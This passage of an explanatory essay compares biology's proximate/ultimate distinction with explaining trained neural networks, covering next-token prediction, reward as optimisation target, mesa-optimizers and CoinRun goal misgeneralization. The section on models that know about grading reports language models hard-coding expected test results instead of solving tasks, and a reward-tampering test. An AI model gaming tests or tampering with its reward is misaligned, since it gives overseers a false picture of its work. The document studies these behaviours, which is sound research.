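Rapid weight changes alone would not remove the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. A weight might change in a millisecond, but at any given moment the weights' history would affect what the network computes only through their current values. Similarly, a physiologist can study a bird's muscles although they change with every flight. Rapid change only makes measurement harder, because there is less time to examine the network before it changes again.

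Whether the learner keeps its changed weight between prompts matters more. Suppose the one-weight learner saves its weight of 2 after the first prompt, and a new user then gives it one example, (1, 3). With a learning rate of 0.4, one step takes the weight from 2 to 2.4, and the learner predicts 7.2 for an input of 3. A fresh copy would go from 0 to 1.2 and predict 3.6. The prompt and the original file of weights are the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the first learner kept its weight from an earlier conversation.

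To predict such a system's answers, a researcher needs its current weights and notes, not just the file its developers released. With those in hand, knowing the earlier conversation doesn't improve the prediction. Lasting memory therefore adds to the state that a proximate explanation has to describe, and two copies of a released model may soon need different explanations. But if the rule for updating stays the same, what the system has learned in use is still clearly distinct from why it learns that way, as it is for the gosling, which also has a lasting memory.

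Feedback into later training can remove that difference. Suppose a system's experience continually changes both what it knows and the slow weights that control how it learns, with no separate training stage. In each conversation, the system would use its current way of learning and also help produce its next one. Nobody could draw the line at the end of training, because training would not end. Of the three features, feedback is the one that would remove the boundary, but it also requires persistence, since a change that disappears after each conversation can't shape later ones.

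The boundary between two periods in a network's life would disappear. The two questions would remain, because a researcher could save the system's full state at noon and ask both how that state produces an answer and how it arose. The second answer would have to describe how the system had been working all morning, as it does for models that train on their own outputs. The researcher would also have to give a time with each explanation, since an account of how the system learned at noon might be wrong by evening.

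## Inferring a network's goals and methods from its training objective

People often rely on a network's training objective when they don't fully know what its trained weights compute. They argue that because developers trained a language model to predict the next token, that is all it does, or that a model trained on rewards must want reward. Both arguments infer how a network works or what it pursues from why it has its weights. Biologists and psychologists have long disagreed about the same kind of inference, from an organism's evolutionary history to its mechanisms.

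### The phylogeny and ontogeny fallacies

Lickliter and Berry (1990), in *The phylogeny fallacy*, objected to the idea that a growing individual gets some of its information from phylogeny (its species' ancestry) and the rest from experience during ontogeny (its own development). They thought that genes, body and surroundings build every trait together, so psychologists need not divide explanations of development into proximate and ultimate, and they considered that division itself the fallacy.

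Hochman (2013), in *The phylogeny fallacy and the ontogeny fallacy*, objects that only people who already accept this theory of development would recognise the mistake. In his revised definition, someone commits the phylogeny fallacy by presenting an evolutionary explanation as a proximate one, usually by appealing to a "genetic program". For example, a psychologist argues that a trait helped our ancestors and concludes that a program in the genes produces it, without describing the program.

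Hochman illustrates the danger with Celia Moore's research on rats. A reflex that male rats need for mating depends on the activity of certain genes in the spinal cord. Those genes become active because the mother licks the pups, and she licks males more because of a chemical in their urine. Someone who knew only about the genes might mistake this process for a genetic program, and knowing that the reflex helps rats reproduce would not be enough to work out how it develops.

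Evolutionary reasoning can still suggest what to look for. Hochman does not object to the claim that people have a specialised mechanism for recognising faces, because researchers have found a brain region that supports it.

The ontogeny fallacy is the reverse mistake of offering a proximate explanation in place of an evolutionary one. Hochman imagines that we know every step by which a dark-skinned man's skin developed, and the same for each of his ancestors. We still wouldn't know why populations in sunny regions tend to have darker skin. According to the leading hypothesis, dark skin protects against ultraviolet light, while fair skin lets people make enough vitamin D in dark winters. From this hypothesis, but not from the record of development, we can infer that a fair-skinned person would probably have dark skin if their ancestors had lived near the equator.

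Rama describes the phylogeny fallacy in Mayr's terms, as giving a "why" answer to a "how" question. If the line between proximate and ultimate causes is drawn at the end of training, someone commits this fallacy by citing the objective when asked how a network's weights produce an output. Someone would commit the ontogeny fallacy by offering a log of every weight update as the whole reason the news summariser copies opening sentences. That explanation would leave out that the scoring rule favoured copying, so runs with quite different updates would probably have ended the same way.

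An answer to a "why" question can cite a mechanism, as the explanation of the peacock's tail does. Critics accused Bowles and Gintis of giving only a proximate cause for the evolution of human cooperation, namely people's readiness to punish rule-breakers. Hochman defends them because they also tried to explain why this readiness persists even when punishing harms the punisher.

### Executing adaptations

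Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe a related mistake about goals. Selection is a feedback process, so it looks a little like the pursuit of a goal. People say that this "goal" is reproductive success and then assume that organisms share it. Some biologists have come close to this view. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the varied social strategies within a species could all express one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible.

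Tooby and Cosmides reply that past selection built particular mechanisms, which now produce behaviour whether or not it still helps. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in. If its behaviour suits those conditions, it is because they resemble the ones its ancestors evolved in. In their well-known phrase, organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. Someone who salts an egg is acting on an evolved taste for salt and need not be trying to have more children. The taste persists even in people who already eat too much of it.

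Organisms can still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms contain goal-seeking parts, which adjust behaviour until the world matches an internal representation. A system can also pursue a goal by executing a mechanism. A chess program only executes instructions, but those instructions can make it search for the move with the highest score. Researchers have to study the mechanism to find out whether a system has a goal and what that goal is.

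Hochman accuses Tooby and Cosmides themselves of the phylogeny fallacy, because they write that organisms execute inherited developmental programs and they infer these programs from evolutionary reasoning. The criticism is fair where nobody has found the program. It doesn't affect their argument about fitness, which is only that a particular goal doesn't follow from a history of selection.

### Trained to predict the next token

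"It only predicts the next token" is true of a language model's output and its pretraining. People who use the phrase dismissively usually mean something about its method, that the model strings words together from statistics about which tokens follow which. This does not follow from the training objective, because many different sets of weights can fit the same data. Nanda and colleagues' addition network, for example, first memorised its sums and later computed them, although its objective never changed.

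In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that dismissing an AI as just a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, partly by giving it ways to learn. One of these may be predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone doing arithmetic follows steps such as carrying the one, without thinking about reproduction or prediction. Alexander expects the same of language models, which were trained to predict but may have learned methods that need not look like prediction.

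His best evidence concerns a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude decides where to break lines in text of limited width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the width. It could use a separate feature for each possible count, but lines of 100 characters would then need 100 features. A single feature that grows with the count would avoid this but be too imprecise. The researchers found that Claude uses a method no one could have deduced from the instruction to predict the next token. It represents the counts along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them, in effect, by rotating one curve against another.

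The example shows that we can't reliably infer a network's methods from its training objective. It doesn't show that language models understand what they write, and Alexander's suggestion that their workings amount to a model of the world is a guess. He also admits that his comparison mixes levels, because the proper counterpart of evolution is the company that designs a model for profit. Token prediction corresponds to the brain's learning by prediction, and the comparison with brains is only as well supported as the theory of predictive coding.

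Alexander leaves critics' other arguments for later, such as that language models tend to make things up and that tokens differ from sensations. Some of his readers objected that predicting a sentence is different from having a reason to say it. This is a good objection to treating people and language models as alike, but it does not support the original inference, because a system without reasons of its own could still use sophisticated methods.

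### Errors that the objective predicts

A model's training objective does tell us something about how the model behaves. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) used the task that language models are trained on to predict where they would fail. They reasoned that a model that has learned which texts are probable should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on a task where probability ought not to matter.

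A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is a proverb or nonsense, but GPT-4 decoded messages far better when the answer was a probable sentence. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", that had little to do with the input.

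McCoy and colleagues explain such errors by the influence of a prior, the probability of a text before the model takes the cipher into account:

P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

Suppose the right answer to a cipher is an odd sentence, and a famous saying is 10,000 times as probable beforehand. If the model's reading of the cipher favours the right answer by only 1,000 to 1, the saying is still 10 times as probable. If the right answer is instead an ordinary sentence, and the saying is only 10 times as probable beforehand, the same reading makes the right answer 100 times as probable as the saying. A program that shifted each letter exactly would rule out the saying, so the prior probabilities would make no difference.

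The model also made another kind of error, sometimes producing sentences about decryption and ciphers, apparently because the instructions contained such words. Probability helps explain this too, since text that follows a discussion of ciphers is often about ciphers.

These results strongly support reasoning from the objective, because someone might have expected GPT-4 to perform equally well on every message in this task. They are weaker evidence about the algorithm, since a network could combine a prior with a noisy reading in many ways.

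The results also apply to models from 2023. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If such a model decodes one letter at a time and checks the result, it should read the cipher much more precisely, and the prior should matter less. Later training that rewards correct answers may also weaken the effect, although the prior could still change the answer when the model skips a step. A researcher can test how much the effect has weakened in a given model by repeating the comparison with probable and improbable messages of the same length and shift.

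### What a reward does during training

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a policy trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its aim. Textbooks commonly describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward, which makes it sound as if the trained policy must have that aim. The later LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target.

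Turner was concerned with training methods that adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of these, training on a response y to a prompt x changes the weights by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The reward r sets the size and direction of the step, which makes the computation that produced the response more or less likely to occur again. The policy π doesn't receive r as an input, so it can earn high rewards without representing them. If an agent earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. They strengthen computations about the reward itself only if the agent already has them and they help produce the rewarded action.

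Training that selects for high reward does not have to produce a policy that seeks reward, even eventually, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing organisms that pursue reproductive success itself.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which guide an agent's actions, from success metrics, which evaluate the results so that the agent can learn. Once training ends, only the target states affect what the agent does. People keep learning, so in them both processes run at once and are easier to confuse. According to the essay, the comparison with evolution is unhelpful here because humans are born with few target states and learn most of them from feedback during their lives.

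Turner's argument shows that the definition of a trained policy does not imply that it wants reward. It leaves open whether some policies do want reward and what the others pursue, if anything.

### Objectives inside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what people optimise a system for from what the system itself optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on a standard it explicitly represents.

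Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. Its standard is the training objective, also called the base objective. If the trained network also does its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and call its standard the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard training happened to find that led to good results on the training data, rather than one that a person wrote.

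"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a trivial one, which is to do whatever it does. A behavioural objective is informative only if it is simpler than a list of the system's actions and predicts new ones.

In one of their examples, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns 1 point for reaching a door. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit all of its training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned the second objective would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

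Hubinger and colleagues compare people who choose not to have children with a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from evolution's. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny and use it mainly to illustrate the concepts. They also accept that many networks, such as ordinary image classifiers, may not be optimizers, so researchers must establish that a network has a goal before asking what that goal is.

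### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to show an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers placed it at random reachable locations.

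The trained agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but scores badly because it behaves as if it had a different objective.

No one could have predicted this from the name of the reward. A second program could give 10 points for reaching the end of the level instead of for getting the coin. In every training level, both programs would give the same points at the same moments. If two agents, one trained on each program, started with the same weights and made the same random choices, every update would be identical, and so would the finished networks. It would then be odd to say that one network had the goal of getting the coin and the other had the goal of reaching the end.

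The same point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an observer initially gives "go to the coin" a 90% chance of being the agent's objective and "go to the end" a 10% chance. A million successful training levels leave these figures unchanged, because both objectives predict the same paths. Now the coin is in the middle of a level, and the agent runs past it. If this has a probability of 0.01 under the first objective and 0.8 under the second, the chance of "go to the end" rises to

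(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

"Go to the end" might still be the wrong description of the agent's goal. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the actor behaved as if its objective was to move right, while the critic gave high values to being at the wall.

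Other games produced different mismatches. In one, agents trained to reach a yellow line then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the route to the gem crossed the line). In another, agents earned points only for opening chests but needed keys to do so. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were later plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

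The CoinRun agent may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that can't see the coin will often run into it anyway, but Langosco and colleagues found that theirs missed it less often than such an agent would. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, reports an accidental success rate of 55.50%. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The two experiments use different baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable, but neither experiment is good evidence that the agent sought the coin.

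Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the problem by putting the coin at a random place in just 2% of training levels, after which agents went for it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The reward was always 10 points for the coin, so the difference came from the variety of levels rather than the objective.

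Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. They compared the probability of its path if it had some goal, averaged over possible goals, with the path's probability under policies that had none. In a simple maze, a path to the goal's old location was about 8 million times as probable if the agent had a goal as if it had none. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved, the test gave only a 7% chance of goal-directedness. The method is impractical in complex environments and looks only at behaviour. As the researchers say, their experiments do not show that any network was a mesa-optimizer.

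### Models that know about grading

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned from images and had no exposure to the concept of a reward, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and the training of AI systems before its reinforcement learning begins. This weakens part of Turner's argument, as he has since accepted. Some of the model's responses may already include reasoning about how to score highly, and if those responses receive higher rewards, training will make such reasoning more common.

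By 2025 there was evidence that some language models represent how people or programs grade them. Models given programming tasks sometimes wrote the expected test results into their code instead of solving the problem, and some mentioned rewards or graders in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Further reports followed in 2026. In these cases, a model's goal may be close to what its training measured, and an observer could predict its behaviour quite well by assuming that it seeks a high score.

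Critics of Turner take this as proof that language models do pursue reward. He replies that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from valuing the score. The distinction is sound, but it can be hard to apply. A model that writes "I need to get a high reward" might mean only that it should do the task well. It might also be repeating what it has read about AI systems, treating the score as a means to something else, or valuing the score for its own sake.

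A better test would separate a high score from success at the task. Suppose that a model receives 200 programming problems, each with an accurate note that a fault in the grader will give full marks to an empty file and none to a working solution. If the model nearly always submitted the empty file, and did the equivalent in other kinds of task, that would be good evidence that it sought the score, provided no one had told it to maximise its score. When researchers at Anthropic gradually led a Claude model towards changing its own reward function, it almost never did so. This is some evidence against the idea that it sought reward above all, although training that discouraged tampering could also explain the result.

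Sometimes it is unclear whether the reward or the model's generalization from it was at fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the conjecture that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, competently answered questions about committing crimes because of goal misgeneralization. It labels the example speculative. One could investigate by checking how the reward model scored such answers. If it scored them highly, InstructGPT was doing what its training rewarded. Misgeneralization would be more plausible if the reward model scored them low or had never been given any to score.

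The distinction affects which remedy is appropriate. According to the same paper, giving a planning agent a better model of its surroundings would probably reduce clumsy mistakes, but if the agent judges its plans by the wrong standard, a better model could make matters worse by helping it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### How much an objective supports

These cases suggest that a training objective is better evidence for some claims about a network than for others. The table lists the claims from best to least supported.

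| Claim about the network | Support from the objective | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How it behaves on familiar inputs | Strong, if training succeeded | Its results on new inputs of the same kind |
| Which errors it tends to make | Moderate; the objective may suggest the direction but seldom the size | Comparisons between inputs that differ only in the suspected cause, such as the probability of the right answer |
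| Which algorithm it uses | Weak; the objective mostly excludes methods that would fit the training data badly | Interventions on the trained network, such as activation patching |
| Which goal it has, if any | Weakest | Situations in which the possible goals call for different actions, and interventions on whatever seems to represent the goal |

Even the strongest of these inferences depends on training having worked, which researchers have to check. The two-response policy that began by giving its better response 1% of the time gave it only about 2% of the time after 500 steps, although its objective favoured that response. But once researchers have measured a network's results on inputs like those in training, they can often predict its behaviour on more such inputs without knowing how it works.

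The order is a rule of thumb. For modular addition, the objective, the architecture and a limit on the weights were together enough to predict that a network would use waves, but not whether it would use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

A network's goal can be easier to establish than its algorithm if "goal" means only a behavioural objective, since moving the coin an agent was trained to reach is much simpler than taking its network apart. But a claim about a mesa-objective is partly a claim about the algorithm, because it implies that the network searches for outputs that meet an internal standard. Supporting that claim would require finding the standard in the activations, changing it, and observing that the network competently pursues something else.

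Defining a network's goal as whatever its training selected for would make the inference from objective to goal true automatically, but the inference would no longer predict anything. Training in CoinRun selected equally for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, so we can't use the definition to predict which way the agent will go when the two are in different places. Teleosemantics, a project in the philosophy of mind, similarly uses biological functions to explain what mental states are about, and *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024) examines whether it thereby commits the phylogeny fallacy.
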